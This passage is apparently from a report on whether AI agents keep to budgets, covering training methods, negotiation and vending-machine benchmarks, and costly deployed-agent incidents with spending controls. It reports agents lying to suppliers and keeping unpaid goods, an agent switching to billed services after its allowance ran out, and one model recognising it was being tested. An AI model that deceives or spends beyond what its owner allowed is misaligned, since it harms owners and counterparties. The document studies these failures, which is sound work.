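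### What the agents learned

With a budget of 36 turns on AppWorld, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of tasks within budget, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. Some failures may be due to mistakes on the task rather than overspending, but compliance was clearly weak under the token budgets, where the larger model stayed within the limit on fewer than half of its runs.

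Rewarding only task success made the models better at the tasks but not much better at budgeting. An agent trained this way spent more on harder tasks, but about the same amount whether its budget was small or large. Lamb and colleagues had used this agent's spending to choose the six AppWorld budgets. About 1% of its runs finished within the smallest budget (10 turns), 50% within the fourth (22 turns) and 90% within the largest (29 turns). An agent that ignored its budget would comply at about the same rates, so high compliance is good evidence of restraint only when the budget is small.

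Agents trained with the better reward rules stayed within budget more often, and succeeded within budget more often, than the untrained and success-only agents. Under turn and token budgets, they generally used more turns or tokens when they were allowed more, most clearly on hard tasks. The larger model also made more API calls per turn when it had fewer turns, about 1.9 with 10 turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The success-only agent made about one call per turn whatever its budget, although it was given the same advice about combining calls. These averages leave out runs that went over budget, so the differences may partly reflect which tasks the agents finished within budget.

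In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns, the agent estimated that it needed at most five, sent all seven moves to the second door in a single turn, and finished in four turns. In an AppWorld run with two turns left, the agent combined several deletions into one block of code. This saves turns, but the agent sees no output until the whole block has run. Under AppWorld's general instructions, the agent should write small pieces of code and make sure everything works before any irreversible change, which is harder when turns are scarce. Saving turns also may not save the owner money if the services charge for each call.

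Agents with API-call budgets responded less to the size of their budget. They made many more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the number changed comparatively little with the budget. They may have learned to avoid unnecessary calls in general, which helps them stay within budget without adjusting to its size.

When Lamb and colleagues also counted late successes, the agents generally solved more tasks when they had larger budgets and spent more. An owner who sets a low budget should therefore expect the agent to leave some tasks unsolved that it could have completed with more time.

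### Comparing the rules

To compare the rules, Lamb and colleagues took the best success rate that any rule achieved at each budget and measured how far each rule fell short of it on average, which they call regret. The table covers eight experiments, with four kinds of budget and two model sizes.

| Rule | Mean regret, in percentage points | Budgets at which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% |
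| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Price for going over only | 7.46 | 3.1% |
| Cutoff | 7.56 | 6.6% |
| Penalty for size only | 14.01 | 3.1% |

Dual's two penalties worked much better together than alone. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance but somewhat fewer successes. Lamb and colleagues suggest that its harsh penalty makes an agent hesitant near its limit. Two other rules also penalized spending within the budget and had regrets of about 4 points, so pressure to economize from the first turn brought no clear advantage.

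The order of the top three rules means little, because most of the comparisons trained each agent only once and chance in training can have a large effect. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one experiment with different random starting points, the agents that had only the penalty for size differed from one another by about ten points at some budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few. The regret figures also compare each rule with the best result at each budget, which is partly due to luck, so even equally good rules would all show some regret.

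Gate's advantage over the cutoff is larger, and more surprising because both rules give a reward of 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise. When a run goes over budget, the cutoff ends the record at the limit, while Gate keeps the later turns so the model can learn from them too. If another run in the group succeeded within budget, training makes those late actions less likely. Lamb and colleagues argue that this extra signal is the reason to let agents overspend during training.

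The argument accounts for better compliance more easily than for more successes. Success within budget depends only on what the agent does before the limit, and it isn't obvious why discouraging later actions would improve earlier ones. The benefit is clearer for Sigmoid-Gate and Dual, which give credit for a late success. An agent that can hardly ever finish in time at first can still learn how to do the task from its late successes, and then learn to do it faster. A practical advantage of the cutoff, which the table leaves out, is that training runs are shorter, so more of them could fit in the same computing time.

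### New budgets, harder tasks and another benchmark

An agent could learn to use about 10 turns in one situation and 29 in another without learning to follow a stated budget. Lamb and colleagues therefore tested turn budgets from 4 to 36, including values below, between and above the training budgets. The better agents kept their advantage at these values. The same was true of API-call budgets, but the new token budgets were all within the training range.

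Varying the budget during training probably matters. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines models trained to solve problems under one fixed token limit. They became more accurate within that limit but gained less from larger limits. In one case, the average answer length leveled off at about 5,000 tokens even as the limit kept rising.

The next test used 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving apps the agents had never used. The better-trained agents again generally solved more tasks within budget and complied with the budget more often than the untrained and success-only agents. The larger model's success rate continued to rise as its budget grew past 29 turns, the largest budget used in its training.

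Finally, the agents tried 3,116 tasks from ASTRA, a benchmark for personal assistants that covers email, calendars, messages and contacts. They kept their advantage without further training, on budgets of only 2 to 14 turns. However, Lamb and colleagues had adapted ASTRA so that agents wrote Python code as they did in AppWorld, with almost the same instructions and the same advice about turns, so the habit of combining calls could carry over directly. They did not test whether an agent trained to save turns could also manage money or tokens.

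These results are good evidence that the training changed the agents' behavior, because no software stopped them at the budget. But none of the agents complied perfectly at every budget. Dual's target was an overspending rate of 5%, and because its price has a maximum, an agent isn't guaranteed to reach that target. Lamb and colleagues accept that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. A well-trained agent should reach the cutoff less often and finish its work in more runs.

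The trained agents may also depend on the running total. Lamb and colleagues did not test them without it or without the advice that came with it. The untrained and success-only agents saw the total too, so it can't account for the difference in behavior.

### Training without a running total

Sun and colleagues removed the running total partway through training agents that answer questions by searching. In the first phase, a message at every turn gave the number of searches used and remaining, and the instructions told the agent to consider whether it needed another search. The budget fell gradually from five searches to one. In the second phase, the agent was told only its total budget, at the start, and had to keep count itself. The training program chose a budget more often if the agent was doing badly with it.

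The reward includes a bonus for correct answers that leave searches unused. Suppose an agent with five searches answers correctly after two, leaving 60% of its budget unused. If the other correct runs in its group used between one and four searches, the agent is also two thirds of the way from the most searches to the fewest. The bonus is the product of these two fractions, 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40. The program then multiplies the bonus by the share of runs in the group that were correct, so the incentive to save searches is strongest on easy questions and weak on those the agent usually gets wrong.

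With a budget of five searches, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% correct across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for the best of the other training methods. The bonus did not seem to make the agents stop too soon. On one of the sets, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of questions correctly with the bonus and 34.8% without it. It ran about 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without it (accuracy divided by correct answers per search).

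An agent that averages about one search will rarely reach a limit of five, so these results are little evidence of restraint. Sun and colleagues also tested budgets of six to eight searches, which were larger than any used in training. On Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a gain of two or three correct answers. Searches are easier to count than tokens, so an agent with a token budget might still need the running total. Because the number of searches was capped, the experiment did not measure whether agents would keep to a budget that was not enforced.

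### Effort settings in large models

Developers of much larger models also penalize spending during training, though usually to create effort settings rather than limits on a particular job. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and plans for low, high and maximum effort. According to Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, the company first trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of subject area and effort level, then trained a single model to imitate them. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from *Kimi K3*. Under Gate-Neg, a run that exceeds its budget in training gets a reward of −1 even if it succeeds.

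*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a softer penalty, used both for single answers and for agents that work over many turns. The model's instructions state an effort level from 1 to 100, and the reward falls by

*k* × (reasoning tokens / reference length)

up to a fixed maximum. The factor *k* shrinks exponentially as the effort level rises, so a long chain of reasoning costs the model more reward at level 50 than at level 100. Training compares runs only with others at the same level, so a long run at high effort doesn't lose out to a short one at low effort. Customers can choose low, high or maximum effort, which correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100.

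The training method in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is closer to the cutoff. The effort level sets a budget for each training run, and software ends any run that uses up its budget and gives it no reward for correctness. Shorter answers also earn slightly more reward than longer, equally correct ones. By the end of training, the model performed better for the number of tokens it used and continued to improve at higher effort levels than before.

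An effort level is a vaguer instruction than a budget. DeepSeek's model can use fewer reasoning tokens at level 50 than at level 100, but neither level sets a limit that the model could exceed. The penalty also counts only reasoning tokens, so a model that thinks briefly can still make many expensive tool calls. An owner can't rely on "low effort" to keep spending under $5. Lamb and colleagues trained agents to follow numerical budgets, but only one kind at a time, and they leave budgets in money to future work.

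Most customers can't train a commercial model this way and would need a planner such as INTENT instead. For the larger Qwen model, Lamb and colleagues used 7,680 practice runs for each combination of environment, resource and reward rule. A developer could do this training once for all its customers, provided that the model still keeps to a budget on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

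## Agents that buy goods or run a business

An agent that shops for its owner can lose more on one bad purchase than it would spend on thousands of web searches. Prices are often negotiable, and a seller gains by finding out how much the agent can spend. An agent can therefore stay within budget and still pay far more than it had to. Running a business is even harder, because the agent can't earn money without spending some.

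### Bargaining with a maximum price

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate with one another over motor vehicles, electronic devices and real estate. The researchers collected 100 real products and used 50 of them in the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price it could, reject any offer above its stated budget, and keep that budget secret unless it had to reveal it, but the experiment did not enforce the limit.

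The buyer negotiated for each product with five different budgets. The examples in the table are for a laptop with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700.

| Budget level | How it is set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $1,200 |
| Retail | retail price | $1,000 |
| Mid | halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 |
| Wholesale | wholesale cost | $700 |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale cost | $560 |

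With the low budget, every price the buyer can afford is below the seller's cost, so no deal suits both sides and the buyer should walk away.

Each of nine models negotiated as a buyer with all nine models, including itself, for a total of 2,250 negotiations per buyer. The next table shows how often each buyer agreed to a price above its budget.

| Buyer | Over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
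| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

No buyer went over the retail or high budget, which is easy to avoid because both cover the list price. All the violations came from the three lower budgets, so the rates there must have been about two thirds higher than the overall rates, or roughly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini.

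The weakest negotiators went over budget more often than the rest, which fits Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that better negotiators generally respect their budgets. But o3, the best negotiator overall, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini or either DeepSeek model. Some violations may be GPT-4o's misreadings, since it judged from the conversation whether the agents had made a deal and at what price. A program that compared the agreed price with the budget before paying would have stopped all the real violations.

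### Paying too much within budget

Such a program can't stop an agent from wasting money it is allowed to spend. With the high budget, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price, although they had been told what it was. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked about the budget early, and the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer accepted them without objecting.

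Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Zhu and colleagues observe that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept an offer as soon as they could afford it. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a buyer with $850 can get a $1,000 laptop only at a discount of at least 15%. But this can't explain why some buyers paid more than the retail price. The models in EcoAgent-Bench behaved similarly, spending more on the same easy questions when they had larger budgets.

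An owner might therefore get better prices by telling the agent a figure below the real limit and having software enforce the real one. But setting the figure too low can waste tokens on rounds that can't produce a purchase. Weaker buyers with low budgets often kept bargaining after the seller had named a final price, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds.

Some agents overpay because they bargain badly, not because they ignore a budget. Zhu and colleagues compared several pairs of models on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. Buying from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% from a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more as a result, which is a large sum on a house. The seller's skill mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage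 points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 points.

### Price limits in TERMS-Bench

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TERMS-Bench benchmark and tested 13 models, most of them much newer. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The other side was a program that set its prices by formula and used a language model only to word its decisions. The agent's limit was the highest price it could pay as a buyer or the lowest it could accept as a seller.

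Seven of the models committed no critical violations. The other six committed them in 0.06% to 2.06% of negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate. Critical violations also include prices outside the permitted range and invalid actions, so these rates are upper bounds on how often the agents broke their own price limits.

A buyer could also violate its limit without buying anything. For example, a buyer with a limit of $90 might offer $95 to a seller who needs at least $100. Each model had 600 negotiations where no price suited both sides. Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal in these negotiations, and the other models made none.

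These rates are lower than most that Zhu and colleagues found, and better models are a likely reason. But the setups also differ. Agents in TERMS-Bench stated their prices in a fixed format, and those with adjustable reasoning used the highest setting. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both experiments, hardly ever broke its limit in either.

GPT-4o-mini negotiated poorly, reaching a deal only 52% of the time when a price existed that suited both sides. Zhang and colleagues score an agent by the share it captures of the gap between the two sides' limits. If a buyer can pay up to $100 and a seller will accept as little as $80, a price of $86 gives the buyer $14 of the $20 gap, or 70%. A failed negotiation scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A fixed rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance toward its limit with each offer scored 39%.

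Losses from bad deals add up when an agent has to cover its costs from the proceeds. In a longer version of the test, seven models each ran a business through a series of deals. The business paid a fixed cost for each period and each round of bargaining, and it closed if its cash fell below zero. Five models stayed solvent in every session and finished with averages of $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

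GPT-4o-mini had no violations in the main test, so its bankruptcies probably came from misjudging which deals were profitable. In a separate test of single deals, it walked away from 66% of them and lost money on about a third of those it closed.

### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simple business for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and has a second agent restock the machine. If it can't pay the fee for ten consecutive days, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. An agent that buys nothing would still go bankrupt, because the fee alone would use up the $500 in 250 days.

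Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current edition, keeps the starting balance and the fee, and ends a run if the agent goes more than ten days without paying the fee. A full run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. Scoring is also stricter, counting only the money in the bank at the end of the year. The original also counted unsold stock at its purchase price, so buying too much did not lower an agent's score.

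The original score also ignored the agent's running costs, although most runs used around 25 million tokens. The new edition's instructions give a price of $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary. Andon Labs reports that models average 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. If the agent paid that price for all its output, it would spend $6,000 to $10,000 on tokens, compared with daily fees totaling $730. Writing less would then be one of the best ways to save money.

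Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's short guide to the benchmark. The table shows the average final balances that Andon Labs published in September 2026, and each balance as a share of that estimate.

| Model | Balance after a year | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
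| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | under 1% |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the real cost of running the models. Provider fees for a simulated year were $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra. Astra cost $706 more than Sol and finished with $1,087 more in simulated money. If the sales had been real, Astra would have come out $381 ahead, a small difference given how much the results vary between runs.

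### Losses that are not overspending

An agent can end with a poor balance without having been careless with money. Suppose it buys 100 cans at $1 each, expecting to sell them all at $2, but sells only 30. It has lost $40, although the purchase may have been sensible given what it knew. But if another supplier had just offered it the same cans for 80 cents, it ignored a lower price. Both kinds of mistake reduce the final balance, so telling them apart requires a record of what the agent knew at the time.

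In the original Vending-Bench, most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson examined began with a misunderstanding about deliveries. An agent would read that its order was due on a certain date, try to restock the machine that morning and get an error because the goods hadn't arrived yet. Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, which still had most of its $500, decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

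Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when about half of its starting money remained, even though it had a tool for checking its balance.

In its most successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made wasteful purchases, ordering new products when the machine ran low although it had plenty in storage. The original scoring counted this stock as wealth, which hid the waste. Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the task for five hours, but only one of its runs ended with more than $500 in cash.

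Backlund and Petersson also tested how GPT-4o mini responded to different daily fees. With a fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, and the agent often just waited for the next day. They suggest the agent lacked the pressure of a recurring cost, but this is only a guess, because they ran each version five times and the results varied widely.

### Whether care with money declines over a year

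Among the early agents, all the main models made far fewer tool calls per day after about day 120 of the simulation. They placed fewer orders and sold less, while the fee continued to reduce their cash. They were neglecting the business rather than spending more freely.

Memory limits don't fully explain this decline. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after filling that space. Across the models, there was almost no correlation between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped.

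Andon Labs reports that the best recent models no longer slow down, using their tools at a steady rate all year, and that they find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. This is good evidence that an agent can manage money competently through thousands of messages, but weaker evidence about the typical model, because the description covers only the top performers.

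Being careful with each purchase can also reduce profits. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th on a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It also knew that it was being tested and remembered details of the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. With real money, it might have ordered more boldly or even more cautiously.

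Other models kept their costs down by lying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. Andon Labs also caught GPT-6 Sol lying to suppliers and keeping goods it had never paid for. Money saved in these ways counts toward the final balance just as money saved by honest bargaining does, so a high score may partly reflect savings that a real owner would not want.

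### Businesses with real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent run a real vending business with help from Andon Labs, which charged by the hour for physical work such as restocking. Under its instructions, the agent had a set starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The instructions also gave the storeroom's capacity, about 30 of each product, and limited orders to not much more than that. The agent still had to judge what would sell and at what price.

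After a poor first phase, the business performed much better in the second. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in the setup, including giving the agent software to keep track of customers. The better results therefore don't show that the agent itself had become more careful with money. Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

Futurism describes a similar experiment at a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive, starting with $1,000. The purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and the business was ruined. The PlayStation order could have come from a bad forecast of what somebody would pay for it or from a failure to consider its cost.

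The agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* choose their own businesses and sell to the public online. In December 2026, the benchmark's page listed 15 of these businesses, all of which were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The two businesses with the smallest losses, $18 and $30, had sold nothing and may have been the least active. A business that printed funeral programs had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money before they find customers, so these losses aren't evidence that the agents ignored costs.

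### Restraint after a cap is lifted

None of the experiments described so far removes an enforced cap partway through a task, so they can't show whether an agent that has worked under a cap stays frugal once the cap is removed. Sonthalia and colleagues came close when they repeated 21 runs without a token cutoff, but those agents started over and had never worked under the cap.

Vending-Bench runs are long enough to test whether an agent obeys a spending limit that nothing enforces, but the agent's only limit is the cash it holds. A profitable year doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed an instruction to spend no more than $200 a week. Lamb and colleagues measured compliance with unenforced limits, but their runs ended after 40 or 50 turns.

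An agent's behavior after a spending cap is lifted is hard to predict. If software has always refused purchases that were too expensive, the agent may have stopped checking prices, and its spending could jump when the refusals end. But its prompt would also contain a long record of modest purchases, which might lead it to keep spending modestly. An experimenter could test this by removing the block halfway through a long purchasing task while leaving the stated limit in place. Comparing these agents with a group that kept the block and a group that never had one would show whether enforcement had any lasting effect.

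## Unexpected bills from deployed agents

Deployed agents have run up bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars in a day or less, without breaking any reported instruction about money. Three incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

| Agent's job | What it was told about cost | What was enforced | What it spent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze images and videos | nothing about metered services | a subscription allowance; a $600 monthly limit did not hold | about $453 in a day | not reported |
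| Scan a hobby network | a deadline, but no known budget | no spending limit | $6,531 | its operator, after 24 hours |
| Correct an accounting ledger | not reported | not reported | about $50,000 in under an hour | not reported |

None of these agents is known to have had a budget, so the incidents are better evidence about gaps in enforcement than about whether agents obey a limit.

### A job that outlasted its subscription allowance

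In July 2026, a developer split a large batch of images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which covers a certain amount of use for a fixed fee. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a first-hand account of one of the sessions.

The developer told the agent to keep working until it finished its batch. The instructions prohibited several things, including using the ChatGPT website, but did not mention metered services, which charge for each use on top of the subscription. The developer had not planned to use any metered services, so they did not think to forbid them.

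When the allowance ran out, Codex displayed the renewal date and a link for buying more credits. Nobody bought credits, but according to the developer, the agent moved its work to other services that billed the owner separately. On July 19, it made 1,917 requests to OpenAI's metered service, which cost roughly $453, or 24 cents per request. These requests used 62.2 million tokens, about 90% of them input. The full cost was higher because the agent also ran up charges with Google, but the developer can't separate those from the company's ordinary use.

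The order of events is less certain than the charges. The passages the developer cites about the metered work come from the first quarter of a 4,439-line transcript, but the limit message appears at the very end. The agent may have reached the limit more than once, or it may have started using metered services before the allowance ran out.

The company's OpenAI account had a $600 monthly spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of that amount, and a $600 cap on automatic card payments. July spending still reached $812.47, about 35% over the limit, and the developer doesn't know why. A delayed limit could miss a one-day burst, but that may not fully explain the overrun. The account spent about $359 on the other days of the month. If that spending was spread evenly, the total passed $600 on July 19 and grew by about $140 more by the end of the month. Even a delayed limit should have taken effect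 in that time.

Codex's request log showed none of the metered charges. The developer found them on the billing dashboard, then shut down the Codex sessions and replaced the account's access keys. But the last requests the developer mentions had ended late on July 19, and the developer doesn't say whether the agent had finished its batch by then or something else had stopped it.

The subscription limit worked as designed, but it capped only one way of paying for the job, not the total cost. The developer had expected the agent to ask before spending money because, in the developer's experience, Anthropic's Claude Code had always done so. Another forum member suggested that Codex should ask for approval before using a metered service, and that each approval should cover a fixed sum for the task. People soon learn to click through a plain request for permission, but a fixed sum limits spending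 even if they approve it carelessly.

### Oversized servers and endless retries

DN42 is a volunteer network where hobbyists practice running internet infrastructure. In May 2026, an agent asked to join so it could build an index of the network. Its request, quoted in Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), included a deadline the following week, when the agent's access to Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire, but no budget. The agent had full access to the AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), so it could rent any AWS resources.

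The agent chose five large servers with 48 processors each, along with supporting services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole system. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and learned of the cost from a $6,531.30 charge on their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

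The agent might have chosen a smaller server if it had compared prices. But it created the duplicates because it failed to check what it had already set up, and an agent that knew every price could make the same mistake. Lan Tian also describes attempts to mislead the agent and waste its paid network traffic, so outsiders may have caused part of the bill.

The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." InfoQ instead blames the unrestricted account access. A better agent might have rented one small server, but restricting the account would have limited the loss whichever agent the operator used.

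The largest of the three bills involved a global financial-services company that used an agent to correct anomalies in its accounting ledger. One record contained a corrupted value, and the agent's formatting tool failed on it. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, and to Pogorelec's (2026) news story about that report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

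The agent made more than four calls per second, at an average of up to $3.33 each. Churchill argues that it needed a spending ceiling, checked by software before every paid action, and a rule to stop and call a person when it met an error it couldn't resolve. At that average price, a $100 ceiling would have stopped the loop after about 30 calls, within seconds. Churchill doesn't report whether the agent knew what its calls cost. Knowing the prices might not have been enough to prevent the waste, since agents that saw prices in Liu and colleagues' API experiment also wasted money on retries.

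### Waste within a fixed allowance

Wasteful runs don't always lead to a surprising bill. *GPT-5.6*, another post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Codex used up an entire usage allowance on July 29 and produced nothing. The log showed about 25,000 calls, and the author suspects that the Codex program was stuck in a loop of restarting and condensing its own history. Because the allowance was an enforced cap, the user lost access for a period but was not charged extra.

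The program around a model can also use many tokens while the agent waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines 3,808 archived Codex sessions. Only 52 used goal mode, which keeps the agent working toward a goal, but they accounted for half of all input tokens. In this mode, the program restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. An agent waiting for a slow process therefore checks on it repeatedly, and each check rereads a history of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. People probably choose goal mode for their longest jobs, so the mode itself is probably not the only cause of the difference. The session that cost dev112 $453 was also in goal mode.

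Long runs can use even more tokens when an agent delegates work. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack describes a single prompt that kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, about two thirds. An owner who watches only the main agent could miss most of the token use in a run like this.

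### Alerts and limits that act late

A spending alert sends a message when an account passes a certain amount, while a spending limit is supposed to reject further requests. Owners can easily overlook the difference because they may set both on the same page. OpenAI's developer guide *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) warns that alerts do not stop requests and that a project's spending limit may not take effect immediately. After the July incident, dev112 advised other developers to treat spending caps as warnings and not rely on them to stop spending.

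A spending limit can act too late if it relies on out-of-date billing data. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and the AWS tool that enforces budgets uses the same data. An automatic budget action can therefore come after an agent has spent the money. Much shorter delays also matter if an agent spends quickly. At the accounting agent's rate, a limit that acted ten minutes late would have allowed more than $8,000 in extra charges.

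Owners can learn about an expensive action sooner by monitoring the action itself. AWS records a server launch within minutes, but the cost may not appear until the next day. An alert on large launches could have warned the DN42 operator while the agent was still setting up, although someone would have had to read it and respond.

Blocking expensive purchases in advance is safer. The owner of an AWS account can block large servers, for example, or allow an agent to use only certain models. These rules don't depend on billing data, so they take effect immediately. But they restrict what an agent can buy, not how much it spends in total. An agent that keeps repeating a setup template could still launch hundreds of small servers unless another rule limits their number.

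InfoQ describes the same delay in a case of stolen access keys. Attackers took the keys from a three-person agency and spent $14,000 on AI models in one day, while the agency's usual bill was $10 to $15 a month. A budget that takes effect hours late does little to limit spending by either a thief or a faulty agent.

### Reserving money before each call

Limits on a whole account also can't show whether a particular task has enough budget left for its next step. An account with a $600 limit might have $500 left when an agent starts a job that should cost two cents. OpenAI's guide provides sample code for a controller that gives each run its own budget and checks that budget before every request to the model.

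Before sending a request, the controller calculates the most it could cost by pricing every token in the prompt at the highest rate that could apply and adding the cost of the longest answer it will allow. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the controller doesn't send the request. Otherwise, it reserves the amount. After a successful request, it records the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

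In the guide's example, an agent has a budget of $0.02 to answer a customer's question about a delivery. The prompt contains 1,200 tokens, and the answer can have at most 250. The prices are invented. Per million tokens, ordinary input costs $4, input reused from the cache costs $2, writing input to the cache costs $8 and output costs $20. The controller can't know in advance how the provider will classify the input, so it assumes the $8 rate for all of it:

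(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

The budget covers the $0.0146 reservation, so the request goes ahead. It costs only $0.01, because just 500 of the input tokens are charged at the highest rate and the answer has 200 tokens. The controller releases the other $0.0046, which leaves $0.01 in the budget. A second request of the same size would need another $0.0146 reservation, so the controller stops the run.

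The controller refuses the second request because it could exceed the budget, which leaves half the budget unspent. The request might well have cost $0.01, like the first, and fitted the budget exactly. A budget of $0.0246 would have allowed it. Owners therefore need to set budgets somewhat above what they expect a task to cost, especially since Nabi and colleagues found that a tight enforced cap lowered coding agents' success rate by 20 percentage points.

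Unlike OpenAI's sample code, Anthropic's dollar cap reserves no money, so a session can finish slightly over the cap. For most owners, a few extra cents won't matter. Reservations are more useful when single calls are expensive or when many run at the same time. Without them, ten parallel requests could all pass a check against the same remaining dollar and each spend it. OpenAI's sample code prevents this within one program, but an owner who runs agents on several machines needs a shared record of the balance, with a single operation that both checks it and reserves the money.

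The provider may still charge for an interrupted request, so the controller keeps the money reserved and permanently stops the run. It also requires developers to turn off automatic retries, because these could create charges that it hasn't reserved money for.

The sample controller covers only model tokens, so web searches and other tools can add to the bill. It also governs only the requests that pass through it, so it would not have prevented the July charges if the agent had been able to pay for its work by another route. The method is also hard to extend to rented servers. A model's answer has a maximum length and therefore a maximum price, but charges for a server continue until somebody turns it off. A controller could reserve a maximum cost for a server only if software also shut the server down at a fixed time.

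### What incident reports leave out

These incidents show that an agent can keep running at its owner's expense after using up an allowance, and that an account with a $600 limit can end the month at $812. One such case is enough to justify a precaution, particularly one as easy to add as a spending rule in the agent's instructions.

It is unclear how often such failures happen. People write about shocking bills but rarely about agents that finished their work for the expected price, and nobody has counted the ordinary runs. Even dev112 describes only one of ten sessions with similar instructions, leaving out the other nine as irrelevant to the incident. The behavior may be unusual if those nine stopped when their allowance ran out, or common if several of them also switched to paid services.

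Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, an analysis by the security company Cyera, includes 137 cases in which agents caused real-world damage. The text classifies 19 as financial harm, but a chart shows only 10. Either number is a share of reported incidents, not of all the jobs agents do. The category also includes trading agents that lost their owners' money, which may have more to do with bad investments than with ignoring costs.

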